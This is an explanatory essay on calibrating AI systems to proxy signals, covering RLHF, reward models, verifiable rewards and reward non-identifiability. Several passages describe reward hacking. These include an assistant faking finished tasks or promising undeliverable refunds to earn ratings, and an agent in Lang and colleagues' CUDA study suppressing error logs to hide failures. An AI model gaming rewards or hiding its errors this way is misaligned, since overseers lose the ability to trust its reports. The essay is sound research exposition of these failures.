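# Calibrating AI systems against sparse or proxy signals, and the problem of non-identifiability

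## How AI systems are tuned to a signal

Developers build AI systems by adjusting them until they score well on some measurement. Often the measurement can't capture exactly what the developers want, because what they want (useful advice, a fair decision, a program without hidden faults) is difficult or expensive to observe. So they use something easier to collect, such as a few thousand human judgements, a pass or fail on the final result, or a score from another AI model. Many different versions of the system may then fit the data equally well, and statisticians call any quantity that differs between those versions non-identifiable. The differences can go unnoticed in testing and appear later, when somebody optimises the system harder or uses it in situations unlike those in its training.

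### Parameters, losses and rewards

An AI system has a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together determine what it does with any input. In a large language model, the input is a piece of text called the prompt. The output is a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and the model writes an answer by drawing one token after another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger of its two models, too many for anyone to set by hand.

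Training is an automated search for parameter values that score well on a single number, called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. In the first phase, pre-training, the loss measures how improbable the model considered each token that actually came next in a huge collection of documents. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an average of $-\log \pi(x_j \mid x_{<j}; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_j$ for the token and $x_{<j}$ for the text before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 1, and adds more the closer that probability was to 0. An algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats with fresh text.

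Pre-training uses a lot of data. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, about twenty per parameter. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that a model trained to continue documents may still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe responses, even after it has also learned to imitate good answers. Developers therefore train it further, with much less data and a different kind of score.

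In this later training, the model serves as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the actions are the possible answers. A reward function assigns a number to every pair of prompt and answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

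Engineers in older fields would call all of this calibration. A hydrologist calibrates a river model by changing its parameters until the simulated flow matches the measured flow, and a developer does the same kind of thing by changing a model's parameters until its output matches a set of judgements. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word in a narrower sense, to mean that stated probabilities match frequencies. About 70 per cent of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent probability turn out to be true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses this narrower sense when it notes that simple scoring rules do not by themselves supply "calibrated probabilities". Non-identifiability is a problem for calibration in the broad sense, and success in the narrow sense doesn't remove it. A model that forecasts customers' ratings with perfectly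 calibrated probabilities is still forecasting only the ratings, whatever they reflect.

### Target, signal and proxy

Suppose a company wants its customer-support assistant to solve customers' problems. This goal is the target. The company can't easily observe whether the assistant meets it, since a customer may find out only a week later that the refund never arrived. However, some customers leave a star rating at the end of a chat. These ratings are the signal, the data against which the company tunes the assistant. They are also a proxy, because they stand in for the target.

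Customers presumably often give higher ratings when the assistant solves their problems. But they also give higher ratings for politeness, speed and answers they hoped to hear, so an assistant might get high ratings by promising refunds it cannot deliver.

Some signals directly measure what developers want. If they want a program that wins at chess, they can use the result of each game. Problems arise when developers can't record what they want and have to use a proxy.

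### Three ways to obtain a reward

Developers can learn a reward function from demonstrations, which are records of an expert doing the task well. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, and the demonstration is a courteous answer that gives a reason and a new date. The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train the model to imitate them. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the expert picks high-reward answers more often than low-reward ones, and looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most likely. One practical version alternates between adjusting the reward function so that the expert's answers score above the model's and adjusting the model so that it scores better under the new reward function. A reward function also covers situations the expert never faced, where a model trained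 to imitate has no demonstration to copy, but this only helps if the recovered function is the right one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give the case of a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the second answer won. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a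 lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A second stage then optimises the policy $\pi$ against the reward model by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the average score of its answers minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Developers include it because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to wander may find answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges them.

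The third set-up, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no reward model where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a typical checker for mathematics. The prompt tells the model to put its final result in a box, and the checker compares the last boxed expression with the known answer, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other tasks that a program can check, including formal proofs, factual questions with an entry in a database, and games with a winner. In a common version of the method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm makes each attempt more or less probable depending on how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem.

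### Who or what produces the signal in 2026

People still write demonstrations, though stronger models sometimes write them instead. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another large language model, describes adding answers written by human experts because training only on machine-written answers tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

Comparisons originally came from human annotators, and some still do. The PRISM dataset, which Liu and colleagues use as their running example, contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. Mu, Helyar and colleagues reported in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an earlier OpenAI paper, that when annotators lacked precise guidance on safety questions, the data could make a model overly cautious or judgmental. Human annotation is also expensive, and language models now do much of the judging.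 For a controlled experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) took all its preference labels from a single language model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train smaller judges on around 164,000 examples.

In training its V4 models, DeepSeek used rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it dropped the separate reward model. The model in training grades answers itself, guided by rubrics (lists of criteria) and what DeepSeek's report calls a "minimal set" of human annotations. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this makes the scoring very robust.

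Other developers mix their sources. The GLM-5 team combines three and is frank about the drawbacks of each:

- Rules are precise but cover only what someone can write down as a rule.
- Outcome reward models, which give one score to a finished answer, are steady and efficient but easier for the policy to exploit.
- Language-model judges, which can write out an evaluation, resist exploitation better but give less consistent scores.

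Language models now also judge work that programs seem able to check. GLM-5's pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics, science and code training came from "judge models or evaluation systems", depending on the domain and the source of the problem. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that routes each attempt to rules, a rubric or both, and uses a language model whenever a rule fails to run. OpenAI has also used language models as graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mentions graders that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward.

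Some of these judges were trained on marks from other models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models marked the same answers, and the judge was trained to reproduce their median mark on each criterion. Taking the median reduces the noise from any one model, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of errors in such judges, points out that agreement with a stronger judge does not establish that a verdict is correct.

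### Sparse signals and proxy signals

A signal can fall short of the target by being sparse, meaning that its observations are too few or too coarse. If one customer in fifty leaves a rating, the support company learns nothing directly about the other forty-nine chats. A single rating for a twenty-message conversation doesn't show which message helped. Automated judgments can also be too coarse. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that an answer may meet some of a user's requirements and miss others, yet receive only one pass or fail.

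Verifiable rewards can be sparse even when every attempt succeeds, because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained a model to get out of a room in a simple game, with a reward of 1 for leaving in time and 0 otherwise. The games in the model's earlier training had allowed 20 steps. With that limit, every attempt would have succeeded and every reward would have equalled the group average, so the algorithm would have learned nothing. The experiment therefore set limits of 4 to 7 steps. The algorithm also learns nothing from problems that are too hard, because every attempt fails and gets the same reward.

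A signal can also fall short because it is a proxy, an observation of something other than the target. Collecting more of it doesn't fix this. From ten million ratings, the support company could learn very precisely what its customers rate highly, but not how many of them got their refunds. Liu and colleagues describe the problem statistically. Each answer has a true utility, which nobody observes, and a score from the learned reward, which differs from the utility by some error. The error may be small on average over the answers that people compared. But training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, including ones whose scores are too high, and some of these may be of a kind that hardly appeared in the original data. Researchers call the result reward hacking. A familiar example is repetitive or long-winded answers that get high scores from the reward model even though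 people don't like them.

Program checks are less exposed to this, but they aren't exempt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, notes that nobody can flatter a program that runs tests, and recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. But it also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that passing tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct, because it can pass every public test and still fail on an input that no test covers. Rubrics break a judgement into parts, but according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they "remain proxy objectives".

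Suppose the support company trains its assistant twice, from two random starting points, and both versions average 4.6 stars. One solves most problems but is a little curt. The other solves fewer and makes up for it with warmth and generous promises. The company can't tell from the score which assistant it has. Likewise, when developers tune any system to a sparse or proxy signal and several settings fit equally well, they can't tell from the fit which one training has produced.

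A toy example that Zeng and colleagues reproduce shows how widely policies that fit the same data can differ under direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. There are three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. The data consist of one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second, so they contain no information about the third. Any policy that sometimes gives the first answer and never gives the second minimises the loss. It could give the first answer 99 times in 100, or once in 100 and the third answer the rest of the time. The two-stage method with its penalty would settle on the first answer, because the penalty rules out anything the starting model never says.

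## What it means for a setting to be non-identifiable

The support company could not tell from a rating of 4.6 stars which of two assistants it had. In a smaller example with only two adjustable numbers, we can calculate exactly what the data leave undetermined.

Suppose a developer wants a reward model that scores an assistant's finished tasks. The reward model can register two facts about each task. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the assistant did the task and 0 if it didn't. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the reviewer believes the assistant did it and 0 otherwise. The score is

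$$a x_1 + b x_2,$$

and training has to find $a$ and $b$. The developer wants to reward work and not the appearance of work, so the target is $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, or (3, 0) for short. The training data are scores from an auditor who knows whether each task was done and gives it 3 points if so, give or take some random noise.

Now suppose the reviewer is right about every task in the data, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. A finished task then gets $a + b$ points and an unfinished one gets none. The settings (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all fit the auditor's scores equally well. But if the assistant later fools the reviewer into believing that an unfinished task is done, these settings give the task 0, 3 and 1.5 points respectively.

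### Identifiability and the compatible set

Each setting $\theta$ of a model's parameters implies a probability distribution $P_\theta$ for the signal. The parameters are identifiable if different settings always imply different distributions, or in symbols, if $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$ only when $\theta = \theta'$. In their economics dictionary entry *identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call two settings observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution. They also call a quantity computed from the parameters identifiable if it has the same value at any two observationally equivalent settings. In the example, $a + b$ is identifiable, while $a$, $b$ and $a - b$ are not.

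It makes sense to ask whether a particular quantity is identifiable from a particular signal, but it makes little sense to ask this of a whole system. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) bases its definition on this pairing of "what we know" with "what we are trying to learn", and the definition applies even without a list of parameters. For instance, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons between answers do not determine both the average and the spread of a reward that varies.

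The compatible set contains every setting that fits the signal equally well. It is also called the feasible set or, in hydrology, the behavioural set. Terminology varies even within econometrics, where Lewbel's *The Identification Zoo* (2019) counts over two dozen terms for identification. In the example, the compatible set is the line $a + b = 3$, which includes (103, −100) unless the developer rules out negative weights. Even then, $b$ can be anything from 0 to 3.

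Training still returns a single setting, which in the example depends on the starting values of $a$ and $b$. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every task, each training step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the difference $a - b$ stays at its starting value. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), and training that starts at (2, 0) ends at (2.5, 0.5).

The developer could get the right answer by fixing $b$ at 0 in advance, which Dufour and Hsiao would call an identifying restriction. But the scores fit $b = 0$ exactly as well as $b = 3$, so the developer needs other evidence for the restriction. Bayesian statistics doesn't avoid this problem. A developer can start with a probability for each setting, but the scores can only change the probabilities for the total. How the 3 points divide between $a$ and $b$ still depends entirely on those starting assumptions.

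### Structural and practical non-identifiability

In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated identification from ordinary statistical uncertainty. As Basse and Bojinov quote him, identification concerns "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". If the reviewer can't be mistaken about the kind of task in the data, a billion more such tasks will leave the developer on the same line. This is structural non-identifiability, which remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. In practical non-identifiability, the data could in principle determine the setting, but there is too little of it or it is too uniform.

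To see the practical kind, suppose the developer has 10,000 scored tasks. In 9,990 of them $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1. In the other ten they disagree, five in each direction. The noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1. It helps to rewrite the score as

$$(a+b)\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + (a-b)\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}.$$

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, the last term is zero, so 9,990 of the tasks give no information about $a - b$. In each of the other ten, $a - b$ is multiplied by plus or minus one half. Each task adds the square of the multiplying factor to the information, so the total is $10 \times \tfrac14 = 2.5$ for $a - b$ and $9{,}990 + 2.5 = 9{,}992.5$ for $a + b$. The standard error, or typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is one divided by the square root of the information. It is about 0.01 for $a + b$ and 0.63 for $a - b$.

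With ten tasks, the developer can usually rule out (1.5, 1.5), because the true difference is 3, nearly five standard errors from the value of 0 that this setting would give. Ruling out (0, 3) is even easier. But the score for an unfinished task that fools the reviewer is still uncertain. That score is $b$, and its standard error is about 0.32, some thirty times that of the score for an ordinary finished task.

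Collecting more of the same data reduces the standard error of $a - b$ slowly. With the same rate of disagreement, a million tasks would bring it down to 0.06, and reaching 0.01 would take 40 million. If the developer could select tasks on which the reviewer was mistaken, with equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, 40,000 would be enough.

*Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), a review of methods from biology, recommends checking for structural non-identifiability first, because the remedies differ. More informative data may fix the practical kind, but fixing the structural kind requires changing the model or what one measures. Biologists and epidemiologists have worked on this for decades because they often fit models with many unknowns to a few noisy measurements. *Observability, Identifiability and Epidemiology* (2020) lists the usual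 causes of practical non-identifiability as noise, measurement errors, sparse sampling and inputs that vary too little to reveal a parameter's effect, the last of which is the main cause in the example.

Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) recommend a diagnostic called the profile likelihood in *On structural and practical identifiability*. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and records how much worse the best fit becomes. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always coincide, $a$ settles at $3 - b$ wherever the analyst fixes $b$, and the fit never gets worse. The resulting curve is flat, which indicates structural non-identifiability. With the ten disagreements, the curve bends upwards, and the values of $b$ for which it stays below a chosen threshold form a confidence interval.

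Definitions differ on how wide that interval must be to count as a problem. Wieland and colleagues prefer a strict rule, under which a parameter is practically non-identifiable only if the interval is infinite on at least one side and enough further data would make it finite. The ten disagreements make $b$ identifiable by this rule. But Wieland and colleagues also describe non-identifiability more loosely, as data too uninformative to determine parameters "with adequate precision". By that standard, whether $b$ is identifiable depends on what the developer needs it for. The looser sense seems more useful for AI systems, because a finite interval can still include both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

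Another approach is to fit the model to simulated data. *A Data-Assimilation-Augmented Optimization Framework for Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2026) generates 1,000 artificial data sets from parameters chosen in advance, adds noise, and fits the model to each. If the estimates scatter widely, real data of the same quality would not determine the parameters either. A developer could do this before paying for any labels. In the two-feature example, the estimates of $a - b$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.63.

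A developer can't use either method to determine whether disagreements are impossible or only rare. If 10,000 randomly chosen tasks contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Even disagreements this rare can matter, because an assistant trained to get high scores may learn to produce them, and then they are no longer rare.

### When the ambiguity matters

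Often a developer doesn't need to know every parameter. To predict scores for tasks that reviewers judge correctly, for example, a developer needs only $a + b$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

They treat a data source as a function $f$. It takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data that $R$ would generate if the developer could collect an unlimited amount. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the developer observes $f(R^*)$, and a sensible learning algorithm will end up with some $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$. It could be any such $R'$. They treat the intended use as another function, $g$, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as a policy. The data source is sufficient for the use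 if, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\text{ implies }\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In other words, whenever the data can't distinguish two reward functions, the choice between them must make no difference to the use.

All possible reward functions can be grouped in two ways. Two functions share a data group if they would generate the same data, and they share a use group if they lead to the same result in use. The data source is sufficient if every data group fits entirely inside one use group, or in mathematical terms, if the partition by data refines the partition by use. If a data group overlaps two use groups, the developer may know which data group contains the true reward function and still not know what to do.

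In the two-feature example with no disagreements, each data box is a line on which $a + b$ is constant. Suppose the developer uses the reward model to train an assistant, and doing a task requires effort worth $c$ points. If the assistant's only alternative is to do nothing, it should do the task whenever $a + b$ exceeds $c$. All three settings give $a + b = 3$, so with $c = 1$ they all produce an assistant that does the task.

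Suppose the assistant has a third option, which is to make the reviewer believe the task is done, with no effort. Faking earns $b$ and working earns $a + b - c$, so working is better only if $a$ exceeds $c$. With $c = 1$, (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) still produce an assistant that works, but (0, 3) produces one that fakes. If the effort $c$ rises to 2, (1.5, 1.5) also produces one that fakes. These differences in behavior appear because the assistant's options and the effort required have changed, while the data and the ambiguity they leave have stayed the same.

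Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. So the developer can't separate $a$ from $b$ by averaging the auditor's scores, ranking them or training another model on them. They also show that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each distinguishes reward functions that the other can't. Scores for tasks that fooled the reviewer would determine $b$ but not $a$, and together with the ordinary scores they would determine both.

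The test gives a yes or no, but a developer may also want to know how bad the ambiguity is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures it by the diameter of a box, which is the largest distance between any two reward functions in it. The diameter depends on how one defines distance. The compatible settings without negative weights have a diameter of 3 if distance is the difference in score for an unfinished task that fools the reviewer, and 0 if it is the difference in score for an ordinary finished task.

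In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied a more realistic version of the example. An AI agent must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Human reviewers compare the agent's attempts, but they see only a log, and the agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons therefore fix only a weighted average of the rewards for the two cases, much as the auditor's scores fix only $a + b$. A reward function can fit the comparisons and still assign any reward, however high, to success with suppressed errors, as long as the reward for success without suppression is low enough to compensate. An agent trained on such a reward function may learn to hide its errors, even if the developer has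 modelled the reviewers' beliefs perfectly.

Lang and colleagues also ran small experiments with a simulated reviewer, using two variants each of this task and a similar one. Standard RLHF, which assumes that the reviewer sees everything, never found the best policy. A version that accounted for what the reviewer couldn't see found it in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a variant of the CUDA task, the remaining ambiguity led it to a policy that hid errors. The other CUDA variant had the same kind of ambiguity, but the method found the best policy there, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. I think a good result is generally a matter of luck when the compatible set contains both good and bad settings.

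*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the comparisons only partly identify the reward. Researchers still analyse new kinds of feedback in the same two steps. For example, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first works out which rewards would produce the same comparisons, then examines what one can guarantee despite the ambiguity.

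### Problems that look similar

Several other problems can also leave a developer with the wrong setting, and they call for different remedies.

An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training sample, so it does noticeably worse when tested on fresh data from the same source. In the same test, (3, 0) and (0, 3) do equally well as long as the reviewer makes no mistakes. Overfitting and non-identifiability often occur together because a model with too many parameters for its data is prone to both.

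Noise makes individual scores unreliable. If the estimates settle on one value as more data of the same kind is collected, the problem was noise, perhaps combined with too little variation. But when $x_1$ and $x_2$ always coincide, all the settings on the line would fit equally well even without noise.

A local optimum is a setting that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. To distinguish this problem from non-identifiability, the developer can train from several starting points and compare the final losses. Unequal losses mean that some runs stopped at a local optimum, while equal losses with different behaviour on new cases suggest non-identifiability.

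Neural networks also have harmless symmetries. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. The individual weights are therefore non-identifiable, but this is harmless because the two settings give the same output for every possible input. We can prove that mathematically for a swap of units, but we couldn't establish it by trying examples. As *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a finite set of tests cannot distinguish hypotheses that agree on every tested case and differ elsewhere.

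### When the assumed model is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer knows how the signal arises. Under misspecification, that assumption is false. In Skalse and Abate's description, the developer assumes that a reward function $R$ generates the data $f(R)$, when it actually generates $h(R)$. The learning algorithm then looks for a reward function $R'$ that satisfies $f(R') = h(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function. This $R'$ may be quite different from $R^*$.

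Suppose the auditor leaves and the reviewer does the scoring. The reviewer also wants to reward finished work, so the true setting is still (3, 0). But the reviewer has only a belief about whether each task is done, and gives 3 points to every task that seems done. The developer assumes that the scores reflect the facts, and looks for $a$ and $b$ such that $a x_1 + b x_2 = 3 x_2$. Once the data include tasks where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, the only solution is (0, 3). The compatible set is now a single point that fits the scores exactly but isn't the true setting, and more data will make the developer more confident in it.

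A developer can test for misspecification by taking cases where the target is known and checking whether the assumed model predicts the signal. Here the developer could independently verify a few tasks, including some that fooled the reviewer, and see that the scores follow the reviewer's belief. The developer could not have learned this from the original scores alone, even if the model fit them well.

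Skalse and Abate argue that some misspecification is unavoidable when the signal comes from people, since no simple model fully captures how preferences lead to behaviour. The harm from misspecification depends partly on identifiability. Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small error in the developer's model of the reviewer's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward, provided the comparisons would determine the total reward of each attempt up to a constant. The theorem doesn't cover cases where ambiguity remains, such as the CUDA task.

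## What demonstrations and comparisons leave open about a reward

In the two-feature example, a developer could separate $a$ from $b$ by finding tasks that fooled the reviewer. Demonstrations and comparisons can leave ambiguities that are harder to resolve, because some changes to a reward function have no effect on what an expert does or on which answer a person picks. Skalse and colleagues identified these changes for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data of each kind.

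Their results concern tasks that take several steps. At each step the system is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$, which may depend partly on chance. The reward for the step is $R(s,a,s')$. A complete run of steps is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps in the future multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

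### Three changes to a reward function

The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

$$R_2 = c\,R_1, \qquad c > 0.$$

Multiplying every reward score by the same positive number only changes the units, so the best policy stays the same as long as the system maximises nothing but the reward. In RLHF, however, training also penalises the system for moving away from the starting model. Doubling every score then has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty's weight $\beta$, so a developer who doesn't know the scale of the reward also doesn't know how strong the penalty is relative to the reward.

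Potential shaping adds a bonus for reaching certain states and takes it back when the system leaves them:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, provided it assigns 0 to states in which the task is over. For example, suppose a support assistant earns 10 points for solving a ticket and nothing for diagnosing it, with no discounting. If a diagnosed ticket has a potential of 4 and all other states have 0, the assistant now earns 4 points for the diagnosis and $10 - 4 = 6$ for the solution, which still totals 10. It can't gain points by repeatedly discarding and redoing the diagnosis, because it loses 4 points each time it discards it. The potential also doesn't change which option is better. If handing a diagnosed ticket to a colleague used to earn 7 points, it now earns 3, and solving the ticket is still 3 points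 better.

Over a whole trajectory, the bonuses and deductions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so the total reward of every trajectory from the same start shifts by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. It is therefore harmless when the developer only wants a policy, but it matters when the developer wants to find out what an expert values, because the shaped and unshaped rewards differ in whether they give a diagnosis any value by itself.

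Skalse and colleagues add a third change, redistribution over successor states. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big],$$

where the average runs over the next state $S'$ that the action might lead to.

Suppose the assistant can restart a customer's router remotely. Half the time this fixes the connection, and half the time it cuts the customer off. One reward function gives 1 point for either outcome. Another gives 10 points for a fix and −8 for a cut-off. Both have a mean of 1, so if doing nothing earns 0, an expert would restart the router under either of them. Then the company switches to a router that a restart fixes only 10 per cent of the time. The first reward function still gives a mean of 1, but the second gives

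$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-8) = -6.2.$$

An assistant trained on the first would keep restarting routers, and one trained on the second would stop.

This error can be arbitrarily large. Rewards of −122.75 for a fix and 124.75 for a cut-off also average 1 on the old router, but they average 100 on the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever redistribution leaves the data unchanged. For any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, and for any chosen average, some reward function compatible with the data gives the action that average in the new environment.

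A developer could rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on what happens next. The restart then has a single reward of 1. But if the people involved care whether the customer gets cut off, this assumption misspecifies the reward, and the assistant will still value a restart at 1 on the new router, where the correct value is −6.2.

### Which data can detect them

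Optimal demonstrations can't detect any of the three changes, and they leave much more open besides. An expert who always solves the ticket shows that solving it is best, but not by how much. Handing it over could be worth 9.9 points or −1,000. Skalse and colleagues express the full extent of this freedom with a function $\Psi$ that assigns any number to each state. A reward function $R_2$ fits the expert's policy exactly when some $\Psi$ satisfies

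$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Here $\Psi(s)$ plays the part of the best return obtainable from $s$. We can choose it freely, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and make every other action worse by any amount. Even this assumes that the expert sometimes takes each of the optimal actions and that the developer knows the policy in every state. In states the expert never visits, the rewards are nearly unconstrained. The only limit is that they can't make it attractive to go there.

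An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the expert usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, with a probability that falls as the loss grows:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A(s,a)}.$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$, minus the best expected return from $s$. It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. $\beta$ measures how reliable the expert is, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the RLHF penalty. If $\beta = 1$ and solving a ticket is 3 points better than handing it over, the expert solves it about 95 per cent of the time. If the difference is 6 points, this rises to 99.8 per cent. The developer can therefore infer from the frequency of mistakes how many points each mistake loses, and so can detect scaling.

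Demonstrations still can't reveal potential shaping or redistribution, because neither affects the advantages. The theorem also assumes that $\beta$ is known. An expert with $\beta = 0.5$ and a 6-point difference behaves exactly like one with $\beta = 1$ and a 3-point difference, so a developer who has to estimate $\beta$ from the same demonstrations again can't determine the scale. Real people may also make mistakes that don't follow the formula.

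Comparisons can detect redistribution, provided people see the outcomes. Show a reviewer one restart that fixed the connection and another that cut the customer off. Under the first reward function the reviewer has no preference. Under the second, the restart that worked is 18 points better, and the reviewer will practically always choose it. How much else a developer can learn depends on what the reviewers compare and on how they choose:

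| Data | Detects scaling? | Detects potential shaping? | Detects redistribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | No | No | No |
| Noisily optimal demonstrations | Yes | No | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Yes | Only if starting states have different potentials | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | No | Only if it changes the order | Only if it changes the order |

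"Noisy" in the table means that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level. None of these data sources provides any information about the reward for a transition that can never happen.

A developer learns more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones. A reviewer who always picks the better trajectory reveals only the order, but if the reviewer picks it 73 per cent of the time, the developer can infer under the Bradley–Terry model that it is better by one point. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing every pair often enough to estimate the percentage for each. When annotators agree on every pair, the Bradley–Terry likelihood keeps rising as the scores move further apart, so no scale fits best.

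In one fixed environment, most of these sources are good enough for finding an optimal policy. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Demonstrations cause trouble mainly when the developer uses the learned reward in a different environment. This may not matter for a language model that answers a single question, since the next state is just the prompt followed by the answer, with no chance involved. It could matter a lot for an agent that uses tools or talks to customers, because websites and people respond differently in different settings. In the example, demonstrations from both types of router would have exposed the difference.

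### Comparisons of answers to the same prompt

When annotators compare two answers to the same prompt $x$, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

Now add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to this prompt. The constant appears in both scores and cancels:

$$\big(r(x,A) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + c(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and so do scores of 7 and 6, because the chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, and this constant can differ from one prompt to the next. However many people compare the answers, one constant per prompt remains undetermined.

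This is potential shaping again, with the prompt as the starting state. According to the table, comparisons of complete trajectories can detect differences in potential between starting states, but only if someone compares trajectories that start in different states. An annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a good answer to a medical question is better than a good answer to a cooking question. Annotators who only compare answers to the same prompt never make such judgements.

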